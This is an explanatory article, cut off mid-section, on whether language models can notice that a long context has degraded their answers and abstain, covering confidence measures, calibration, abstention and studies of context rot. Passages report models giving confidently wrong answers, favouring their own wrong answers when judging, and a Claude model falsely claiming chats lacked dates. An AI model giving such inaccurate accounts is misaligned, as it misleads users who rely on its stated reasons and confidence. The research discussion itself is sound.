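# Can language models detect when their own context has made them unreliable, and abstain?

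## Context degradation, confidence and abstention explained

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use these models to answer questions about material they supply, such as a contract, a codebase or a month of email. The answers often get worse as the amount of material grows, even when the question stays the same and the material still contains the answer. Researchers want to know whether a model can detect this deterioration in itself and then withhold answers that are probably wrong.

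Suppose a lawyer pastes a ten-page supply contract into a chat window and asks how many days' notice either side must give to end it. The model correctly answers sixty. Later the lawyer uploads the whole 300-page deal file, which has the same ten pages somewhere in the middle of schedules, invoices, letters and contracts with other suppliers. The lawyer asks the same question, and the model answers thirty in the same assured tone, although the sixty-day clause still applies. What would it take for the model to reply "I can't answer this reliably" instead?

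### Tokens, context and context degradation

Models read and write tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. At 500 words a page, the lawyer's contract comes to about 6,700 tokens and the full file to about 200,000.

Context is everything the model can read when it produces its next token. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, counts the developer's instructions, every earlier message, documents, images, tool descriptions and tool results. It also counts the model's own output, including any reasoning it writes before it answers. An agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) therefore fills its own context as it works, because each file it opens adds text that the model has to read past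 in the next step.

Every model has a maximum context length, called its context window. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, and others hold 200,000, which the lawyer's file would just about fill. Going over the limit is easy to notice because the system returns an error. Context degradation happens within the limit and produces no error message. The model's answers to the same question get worse because of what has accumulated in the context. Many writers call this context rot.

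Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the decline as gradual. Models remain highly capable on long inputs but retrieve details less precisely. The article attributes this partly to models relating every token to every other token, which makes about 45 million pairs for the contract alone and 40 billion for the file. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones, so models learn less from long inputs. A fixed cutoff would suit a sudden drop, but with a gradual decline many answers at 200,000 tokens are still right, so a person or system has to judge each one.

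*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) points out that making a context longer always changes something else. The other 290 pages of the lawyer's file add length, but they also add notice periods that compete with the right one. The source of the length may matter as well. It can come from a pile of documents, a long conversation or a model's own long chain of reasoning. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others, and a finding about short questions may not hold for any of them.

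### Where a confidence number comes from

Confidence is any number that someone treats as the model's probability of being right. Several methods produce such a number, and they can give different values for the same answer.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), a paper on how to compare models' confidence fairly, shows the model a question and the model's own full answer, then asks, "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" The model replies with a number from 0 to 100. This method works with any model, including those offered only as a chat service. But the number is generated text like any other, and it is not guaranteed to reflect whether the answer is correct.

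Token probabilities can provide a measure of confidence without asking the model for one. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. If the lawyer had offered four possible notice periods labelled A to D, the probability of the chosen letter could serve as the confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of African languages and English, uses this method and rescales the probabilities of the option letters so that they add up to one. The method is harder to apply to free text, because "sixty days" and "60 days" are the same answer but split the probability between them. It also needs access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives.

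Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. The answers can differ because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. If seven out of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that this takes more computation than answering the question once.

Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is true and, instead of using its reply, read off the probability it placed on "True", usually called P(True). The wording of the question matters. In the usual version, the model sees its own answer. Yang and colleagues show it only the question and ask whether it can answer correctly. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) asks whether the information so far is sufficient to make this answer the only correct one. For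 the lawyer, these would be the separate questions of whether "thirty days" is right, whether the model can find the notice period in this file, and whether the file settles the matter at all. A model might do well on one and badly on another.

Finally, a probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer will be right from the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it reads. To train one, researchers ask the model many questions, record that activity, and mark each answer right or wrong. The probe that Yang and colleagues use reads the activity at the last token of the input, so it gives a score before the model has written a word and takes less computation than producing one token. It needs access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers, which come from inputs of some particular length.

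Stated confidence and P(True) involve asking the model about itself, while in the other methods an outside observer measures the model. A probe that predicts errors well therefore shows that the relevant information is present inside the model, but not that the model can use it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence scores can be poorly calibrated or discriminate poorly. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. A model that assigns a probability of 80% should be right 80% of the time, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put it in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Discrimination is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers are.

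Suppose the lawyer asks ten questions about the file, the model gives every answer 90% confidence, and six answers are right. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.60, so the calibration gap is 0.30. The model shows no discrimination, because it gives the four wrong answers the same confidence as the six right ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. A perfect ranking scores 1. Here every pair ties, so the score is 0.5, the same as ranking the answers at random.

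Lowering all ten numbers to 0.60 removes the calibration gap without changing the AUROC. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same case, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 confidence, to show that a perfectly calibrated model can have zero discrimination between right and wrong answers.

A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly while being badly calibrated. If it gives 0.95 to the six right answers and 0.90 to the four wrong ones, the AUROC is 1, and discarding every answer below 0.92 removes all the errors and keeps all the right answers. Calibration is still very poor, because average confidence is 0.93 and accuracy is 0.60. Someone also has to choose the 0.92 threshold, and they can do that only by using questions whose answers they already know.

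Real confidence numbers are spread out, so researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of that group that is right, and confₘ is the group's average confidence. Take forty answers in two groups. Ten have a confidence of 0.90 and six of them are right, which is the gap of 0.30 from before. Thirty have a confidence of 0.70 and twenty-four of them are right, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. Then:

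ECE = (10/40 × 0.30) + (30/40 × 0.10) = 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.15

Across these forty answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. Michael and colleagues measure overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy, which is zero here because too much confidence in one group cancels too little in the other. ECE does reflect these errors, since it ignores the sign of each gap. But it doesn't reflect a worse problem, which is that the answers with *higher* confidence are right less often, 60% of the time against 80%. A lawyer who relied only on the 0.90 answers would do worse than one who relied on all of them. The AUROC, at 0.40, does reflect this problem, which is why *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on models' confidence before and after they reason, reports it alongside ECE.

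ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. Grimbly uses fifteen groups of equal size, while Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus a separate group for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. Small differences in ECE between papers may therefore mean very little.

A confidence score can seem to detect errors when it only tracks context length. Suppose a test mixes questions on ten-page contracts with questions on 300-page files, and the score simply falls as the token count rises. If answers from short inputs are right more often, this score will have an AUROC above 0.5. But it is useless for comparing answers to ten questions about the same 300-page file, because the token count is practically the same for all of them. According to Anthropic, some Claude models receive a running count of the tokens they have used and have left. That count might justify some general caution,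 but it can't identify which answer is wrong.

### Abstaining, refusing and hedging

A model abstains when it declines a question because its answer would probably be wrong or unsupported, and refuses when it declines a request because the request is harmful or disallowed, even if it could comply. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* and note that the two look similar. For example, a model might say "I can't help with that" in either case.

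A hedge still gives an answer. "Probably thirty days, but check the termination clause" is more useful to the lawyer than a flat "thirty days", because it might prompt a look at the clause. Yona and colleagues present hedging as a third option besides answering and abstaining, one that keeps useful information that abstention would lose, provided the hedge reflects the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. Hedging every answer, like giving every answer the same confidence number, doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

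Published abstention rates do not all measure the same thing. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts both expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models know when not to answer, includes caveats but excludes refusals on grounds of safety or policy. A model that habitually hedges would score well under that definition but poorly under one that excludes caveats.

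A further mismatch, more important for long contexts, is that the six scenarios used by Kirichenko and colleagues all involve a problem with the question or the available information. The answer is unknown, the premise is false, the model's information is stale, the matter is subjective, the context lacks key details, or the user's intent is unclear. The lawyer's question has none of these problems. Its answer is definite and in the file, and the model found it when given the contract alone. To abstain here, the model would have to detect that its own performance had degraded. A model could be excellent at noticing that a contract has no termination clause and still be very poor at detecting its own degradation.

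A model can also decline a question it would have answered correctly, which is called a false abstention. A model that declined every question about a 300-page file would never mislead the lawyer, but the lawyer would soon stop using it.

### Three requirements

Three conditions must hold for the model to tell the lawyer "I can't answer this reliably" when it should, and only then.

There must be a signal in the model's internal activity or output that differs between its right and wrong answers when it works from 300 pages. This is discrimination, measured at that context length.

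The model's confidence level must be right at the current context length. Suppose the lawyer's firm has tested the model on short contracts, found that answers with confidence below 0.80 are usually wrong, and set its software to withhold them (Chow's rule and conformal methods are more principled ways to choose such a cut-off). On the short contract, the model gave "sixty days" a confidence of 0.95. On the long file, it gives "thirty days" 0.85. Its confidence has fallen but is still above the cut-off, so the software shows the lawyer the wrong answer.

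The model, or the software around it, must act on the signal. A confidence of 0.40 is useless if nobody reads it and the model has been trained to always answer. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, from control, which is changing what one does as a result. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. The signal and its level belong to monitoring, and acting on them is control.

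Whichever of these fails, the lawyer sees the same flat answer, "thirty days", but the repairs differ. If the level of confidence is wrong, recalibrating on long inputs may be enough. If the model ignores a good signal, a different rule or different training could help. If there is no signal at that length, neither repair will do much, because no cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones when their scores look alike.

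## Five views on whether a model can notice its own decline

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong when the lawyer gets an unqualified "thirty days" from the 300-page file. Some think the model already has the information it needs to recognize that the answer is unreliable. Others think that whatever damaged the answer also damages the model's ability to detect the problem. A third group would rely on an external rule instead of the model's assessment of itself. A fourth blames the way developers grade and train models, and a fifth expects the problem to shrink as models improve. Much of this debate developed around short factual questions, and some of the arguments change when the input is 200,000 tokens long.

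### The signal is already in the computation

A language model computes each token from everything in its context. If the lawyer asks how sure the model is about "thirty days", it computes the reply in the same way from the same 300 pages, so the reply could depend on how long the file is or how many notice periods it contains. If files like this one usually lead to wrong answers, a model could in principle learn to report lower confidence whenever it has one in its context.

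A model wouldn't need to know the right answer to notice that its context has made it unreliable. Seeing that a file contains five different notice periods is easier than working out which one binds the supplier, so a trainee lawyer who can't answer the question can usually still tell that it is unsettled. A model might likewise still detect the problem at context lengths where it has begun to answer wrongly.

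Several groups have produced evidence for this view. A survey by Liu and colleagues lists studies by Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues as suggesting that models show reflective behaviour resembling metacognition. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) cites work by Kumaran and colleagues showing that models use confidence to drive their behaviour. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated before later training erodes their calibration. If so, models get a usable sense of uncertainty from learning to predict text, without special training.

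Even if a model could in principle take the length of a file into account, it may not do so in practice. It would have to learn how its error rate changes with length from the relatively few long texts in its training data. General caution about long files wouldn't be enough, because it can't distinguish the model's wrong answers about a file from its right ones. If the signal exists and the model uses it, confidence should fall on long inputs, and fall most on the wrong answers.

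### The judge reads the same context

Hu and colleagues are themselves pessimistic about long conversations. They argue that a model gradually loses access to earlier turns while its expressed confidence stays high, because models are not "calibrated to their attentional blind spots". Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the one the model is computing. If it gives the sixty-day clause too little weight when the model answers, it may well do the same when the model rates its answer, in which case "thirty days" will still look correct. Hu and colleagues think this helps explain why models that take a wrong turn in a conversation tend not to recover.

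Rodionov and colleagues, who tested models by putting irrelevant text in front of maths problems, are more cautious. They suggest that a model might not estimate its confidence reliably in unfamiliar contexts. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects to stated confidence in particular. It argues that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right.

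Giving the judge a clean context might not be enough. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had models judge wrong answers in a fresh context without telling them which model had written each one. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. Software that stripped out the other 290 pages before asking for a rating would therefore remove one cause of bad judgement but not this bias.

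Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, gives the argument a mathematical form, for errors that a model makes while writing a long answer of its own. He takes a stronger model as the reference. For each token x that the model might write next, the disagreement between the two is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability the model gives that token and p_O is the probability the reference gives it. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

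E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the first part "bias" and the second, the variation from token to token, "risk". The only ingredient the model can compute from its own probabilities is its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the candidates. Entropy appears in the bias but not in the risk.

Suppose the model gives "thirty" a probability of 0.9 and "sixty" 0.1. The average squared disagreement is 0 if the reference gives the same probabilities, and about 4.8 if it reverses them. The model's entropy is 0.33 in both cases, because it depends only on the model's own probabilities. Chakrabarti also found that entropy jumps when a model begins an unsupported claim and then halves within a token, while risk takes three to five tokens to halve. Once the model has written the wrong word, the text that follows from it is easy to predict, so the model appears confident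 again.

The algebra proves only that entropy can't be a full measure of error. A model's internal activity contains much more than entropy, and some of it may correlate with being wrong. Training a probe on answers labeled right or wrong provides the outside reference that the formula requires.

### The omission argument

The problem of relying on an impaired judge is hardest to avoid when the model has missed something altogether. Suppose the lawyer asks whether the contract stops the firm from buying elsewhere. An exclusivity clause on page 212 does, but the model overlooks it and answers no. A wrong answer of "thirty days" can be traced to a sentence in the file, and anyone who looks it up may notice that it belongs to another supplier's contract, but the wrong "no" has no source sentence to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, likewise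 argue that an omission from medical notes leaves no text to point at.

The model's confidence in that "no" can even be reasonable. Say that half of all such contracts have an exclusivity clause, that the model never invents one, and that it overlooks a real one with probability m. When it has found nothing, the probability that there is nothing to find is

P(no clause | none found) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × m)

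On ten-page contracts the model might overlook 2% of the clauses, which gives a probability of 98%. On 300-page files it might overlook 40%, which gives 71%. A model that reports 98% on the long file has reasoned correctly from what it read, but it has overestimated how well it read, and the file contains no information about that.

People who think the signal is there can reasonably reply that the model can detect that the file is long, so with enough practice on long files it could learn that m is now 0.4 and report 71% confidence. That would fix its calibration, but every "no" about a clause of this kind would get the same 71%, whether the clause was absent or overlooked, so the model still couldn't identify which of its negative answers were wrong. The lawyer would do best to accept "yes, on page 212" after a glance at the page and to treat every "no" as unchecked.

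Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AbsenceBench* that models struggle to notice missing text because they have nothing to attend to. Each token in the context supplies a key, a set of numbers that attention uses to determine the token's relevance, and missing text has no keys. They gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. Three models that could find inserted lines almost perfectly in poems, and fairly well in code, scored 56.9% lower on average when they had to find removed ones. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which is consistent with the proposed explanation. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

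This mechanism only partly fits the lawyer's case, because the clause on page 212 is in the file and has keys, but the model's first pass gave them too little weight. A question about confidence is a new query over the same keys, and it might match them where the first one failed. For example, asking "Is there anything about buying only from this supplier?" could find a clause that asking about "exclusivity" missed. So the judge may read the same pages differently, but only experiments can show whether a second reading recovers what the first one lost.

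The wording of a check seems to matter. Fox and colleagues had models compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, it scored a note with added or altered content below the intact version 79% to 94% of the time. It did so for notes with something left out only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Rewording the question changed how often the judges raised an alarm but did not make the alarms more useful. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note helped, but the better of two methods still caught only 36.9% of the flawed notes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar result for missing steps in an argument. Models caught 31% of them when asked a general question and 79% when given a list of error types, with false alarms on 20% of sound arguments in both cases. Asking specifically about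 omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%.

A checklist is less useful to the lawyer, who has already named the clause. Each item would also require another search through 300 pages, whereas a clinical note is short. Splitting the file into thirty pieces and asking the question about each one might well find page 212, but this would avoid the decline without detecting it.

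### An outside rule needs only a ranking

The model's opinion of itself may not matter much if its reliability can be checked from outside, using questions with known answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It uses such questions to set a cut-off on any score that correlates with correctness, such as the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. If new questions resemble the old ones closely enough, there is a mathematical guarantee on how often the answers that pass the cut-off are right.

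The lawyer's firm could collect 200 questions about 300-page files and have staff mark the model's answers. Suppose 120 are right and the model's confidence is never below 0.90. The calibration is poor, but suppose also that 80 of the answers have confidence above 0.97 and 76 of those are right. If the software showed only these 80, 5% of the answers shown would be wrong.

Xu and colleagues also argue against the alternative of training the model to abstain. Few benchmarks reward abstention, so models overfit to those that do, and too much reward for abstaining can make a model abstain indiscriminately.

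The weak point is that confidence may not rank successes above failures. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, reports an average confidence of 77% halfway through, though only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. A cut-off based on past runs could correct for that overconfidence. But the study also found that confidence early in a run does little to predict which runs will fail, and no cut-off can correct for that. The same problem arises with the exclusivity clause. If an overlooked clause and an absent one produce the same score, the software will either show both answers or withhold both.

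Hu and colleagues object more broadly that an outside detector also has to be calibrated, so adding one only shifts the calibration problem to the detector. This seems too strong, because calibration takes only 200 marked answers and the firm can check the result. The objection does hold when the firm moves from short contracts to long files, because unless it marks some answers from the long files, it won't find out if its cut-off has stopped working.

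### Grading and training reward an answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam, who guess because a guess might earn a mark and a blank earns nothing. Most benchmarks score models the same way, and developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Vempala's talk on this work, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, adds that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) again attributes hallucinations to headline measures such as accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) concludes that models don't have to hallucinate, since they can abstain when uncertain.

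Human preferences may have the same effect. Hu and colleagues cite user studies in which people often prefer confident, direct replies, and they argue that training on human ratings makes models more helpful but less well calibrated.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) shows that a model can judge something correctly and still leave it out of its answer. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. When Zyskind built the answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the cited papers, the figure rose to 95%. He did not test long files, and his result doesn't show that incentives caused the gap.

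Kalai and colleagues' argument holds even if models don't know when they are wrong, as long as models are sometimes uncertain and guessing is then rewarded. But the lawyer needs the model to be less certain about "thirty days" than about its correct answers. Otherwise, a better marking scheme gives it no reason to withhold that answer. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, also found models giving up on long searches well before their context windows were full, which incentives alone don't explain.

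### Newer models lose less

The optimistic view is that miscalibration is a temporary limitation that will go away as models become more capable. Hu and colleagues give the clearest statement of this view, though they argue against it. There is still a reasonable case for it. Fu and colleagues regard finding one odd sentence in a very long text as an essentially solved task. If a model's error rate on 300-page files falls from 40% to 2%, even perfect abstention can prevent only two wrong answers per hundred questions.

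Published results also go out of date quickly. Computer scientist Mark Finlayson says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns against turning a dated result into a present-tense claim about all language models, though it acknowledges that a later model may perform similarly.

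*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the context grew longer, even when models retrieved all the evidence. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which models with 70 billion parameters were no better calibrated than models with half a billion. Among the 22 models that Zyskind compared, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their reports.

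Chakrabarti makes the strongest claim, that bigger models are less reliable, but his figures support only the narrower claim that bigger models decline more over the course of an answer. On one benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model made unsupported claims 63% of the time at the start of an answer, and that rate rose by 14% of its value, to about 72%, by the end. The largest model's rate rose by 153%, from 11% to about 28%, but remained much lower than the smallest model's throughout.

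### Which views can be true together

The signal view and the incentive view fit together well. If incentives are the main obstacle at 300 pages, the model must still hold a signal at that length. Rewarding abstention would work poorly if the model's judgment were impaired, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would withhold many right ones. Changing the reward and checking which answers the model then withholds would help show whether the obstacle is incentives or impaired judgment.

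Whether a model can judge its own reliability may depend on the kind of error. A model that finds five conflicting notice periods and can't choose between them can see a reason to doubt its answer, but one that overlooks an exclusivity clause has little sign that anything is missing. The same model could therefore be good at doubting the first kind of answer and bad at doubting the second.

An outside rule can work even when the judge is impaired, as long as some score still ranks the answers. That score may come from a different model or a keyword search. Optimism about newer models is compatible with any explanation of why current ones fail, and conflicts mainly with the claim that the problem grows with scale.

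The views lead to different expectations for inputs as long as the lawyer's file. Fabrication here means giving a specific answer when the context contains none, such as naming a penalty for late delivery when no contract in the file sets one.

| View | Confidence | Fabrication | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is there | Falls with accuracy, and furthest on wrong answers | Invented answers get lower confidence than supported ones | Rises with length, mostly on questions the model would get wrong |
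| The judge is impaired too | Stays high as accuracy falls, especially for "there is no such clause" | Rises, with confidence much like that of supported answers | Tracks errors poorly; a missed clause may look like a justified "not in the file" |
| An outside rule is enough | May be far too high, but still ranks answers | The model may invent as much as before, but the rule withholds most of it | Works if the cut-off comes from long inputs; may fail if it comes from short ones |
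| Incentives are the obstacle | Internal signals fall while the wording stays assured | Rises as the model guesses more, and drops when wrong answers cost something | Rare by default; rises on the right questions when the reward changes |
| The problem is fading | Changes little in newer models, because accuracy changes little | Stays close to its rate on short inputs | Seldom needed |

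## How much answers still degrade as the context grows

Whether models can detect their own decline on long inputs matters little if newer models hardly decline. Most of the evidence for context degradation comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and their successors no longer show all of it. Newer models are much less likely to miss a fact because of where it sits in a long text. Other kinds of degradation have persisted more, and some of them have little to do with length.

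### Finding a fact in the middle

The best-known result, from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), is that models answering questions about sets of documents often did best when the relevant information came at the beginning or end of the input, and significantly worse when it came in the middle. According to LLM Stats, a site that tracks model performance, the main version of the test used 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position from first to last. With the passage in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it got with no documents at all.

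Newer models have much less trouble with facts in the middle of long contexts, so the lawyer should no longer expect the sixty-day clause to be much more at risk around page 150 than on page 1 or page 300. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same test on every model, fitted a trend line against release date, and used it to estimate the effect on 30 September 2026 as a fraction of its original size. They call a finding expired when a fifth or less of the effect remains, and trouble with facts in the middle of long contexts is one of the 22 that have expired. If the original loss was 20 points, the trend puts it at 4 points or less on that date.

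Queen and Zou point out, though, that a finding can stop holding for models in general while the effect stays strong in some individual models. A firm that runs a small, cheap model on its own computers would therefore still need to check whether that model's answers degrade as the context grows.

Earlier studies of how a document's position in the context affects answers often contradicted each other. In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026) repeated the tests on recent models and found that the disagreement came partly from using small sets of question topics, which could hide or exaggerate the effect of order. In a more realistic test, where an imperfect search system chose the documents, the effects of document order and context size depended strongly on the quality of the search and on the model. Position may therefore still matter in a particular product, but a general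 rule such as "keep the important page out of the middle" no longer has much support.

This doesn't settle whether length hurts, because a model could be equally good at finding a fact on any page and still get worse on every page as the file grows. The next experiments found roughly this pattern.

### The same question in a longer text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma would benefit commercially if long inputs turned out to be a problem, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. However, it published its code, and it kept the question and the sentence that answered it fixed while changing only the amount of text around them. This avoids a weakness of many earlier tests, which became harder as they became longer.

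Chroma started with the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. Models score almost perfectly on the usual version, where the question and the hidden sentence share wording, so matching words is enough. Chroma wrote eight answer sentences for each question, some close to it in meaning and others only loosely related. On short inputs, the better models could find even the loosely related sentences. As the inputs grew longer, accuracy fell, and it fell fastest for the loosely related sentences. Moving the sentence among 11 positions in the text made no notable difference. The lawyer's file could easily contain a similarly hard case, such as a clause that lets either side "withdraw on sixty days' written warning" and never mentions notice or ending the contract.

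Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The distractors included advice from a professor and advice from the classmate that the author had since rejected. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the context got longer. Notice periods in other suppliers' contracts would be distractors of this kind. But the test used only one answer sentence per topic, so the warning from Gabín and colleagues about small topic sets applies to it.

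The model families failed in different ways. GPT models had the highest rate of made-up answers and often gave wrong answers confidently. Claude models had the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that no answer could be found.

The same habit affected results on a more realistic test, in which models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. They saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning before answering helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they abstained. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the day the user planted tomato saplings. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chats didn't give the dates, although they did and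 the answer was six days.

An accuracy score counts that reply as wrong, just like an incorrect number of days. Claude's measured decline therefore overstates the harm to a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. But the reply gave a false reason. A model that had detected its own difficulty would have said that it might have missed the dates. A lawyer who reads that the file contains no notice period may conclude that the contract has none and advise the client accordingly.

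The organisation of the text also affects performance. When Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences, keeping the length the same, all 18 models did better on average than they had with coherent essays. Chroma doesn't know why. Perhaps well-organised text gives the model more irrelevant material to follow. If so, a well-written 290-page legal document would degrade answers more than the same document with its sentences shuffled.

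### Length with nothing to read

Added text usually brings distractions, so Chroma's results can't show whether length alone does harm. Yufeng Du and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to recite the facts and question, and counted any deviation as a failure. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them still dropped by 24.2%.

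They then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell. It fell even when the facts came after the blanks, right next to the question. In that setup, with 30,000 tokens of blank space, the loss reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B, another small open model.

In the last version, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The only difference from the short version was the distance between those words, which matters because a model keeps track of every token's position. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on school maths and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming. Du and colleagues link this drop to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

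A model that lowers its confidence only when it detects conflicting clauses would not do so here, because there are none. It would have to lower its confidence based on distance alone.

It is unclear how far this carries over to larger models. The researchers could mask tokens only in the two open models. They tested three commercial models with blank space, and most losses were far smaller. At 30,000 tokens GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, 3.1 on programming and 1 on general knowledge. It lost nothing on adding up three numbers from a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on school maths. The exception was a Claude model whose general-knowledge score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing randomly among the four options would score about 25%, so a score this low suggests that many replies didn't pick an option at all. The Claude scores for addition and programming are also identical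 at every length, which looks like a copying error.

In one of the paper's examples, the problem gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it works out that x2 is 100, then states three steps later that x2 has no known value and that the problem can't be solved. Here, as in the reply about the tomato saplings, the apparent abstention is a result of the degradation. If a model abstains more often as its context grows, that doesn't by itself show that it has detected its own unreliability.

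As a remedy, Du and colleagues also had the model recite the relevant facts and then answer from the recitation alone, as if in a new chat. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. The lawyer could do the same by asking for the termination clause word for word and pasting it into a new conversation. But if the model quotes another supplier's clause, the answer will be wrong and nothing in the new conversation will show the error.

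### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Answers can degrade at much shorter lengths in conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or captioning a table, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user begins by asking how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

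Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message.

Context length can't be the main cause of the decline, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performed worse even when the instruction came in two pieces, and only one of the six tasks involved long documents. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier wrong attempts.

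They also had the user restate every piece in one final message, which makes it possible to estimate how much the earlier conversation lowers the score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the list of pieces with nothing before it, and 76.6% when the same list came at the end of a conversation. The list contained all the information both times, so the 14-point drop comes from the earlier conversation.

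Averages hide a difference that matters for detecting errors. Suppose a model gets 60% on ten instructions, each tried ten times. It might solve six of them every time and the other four never. Or it might solve each of them in six tries out of ten. Laban and colleagues separate these cases with two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores for an instruction

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

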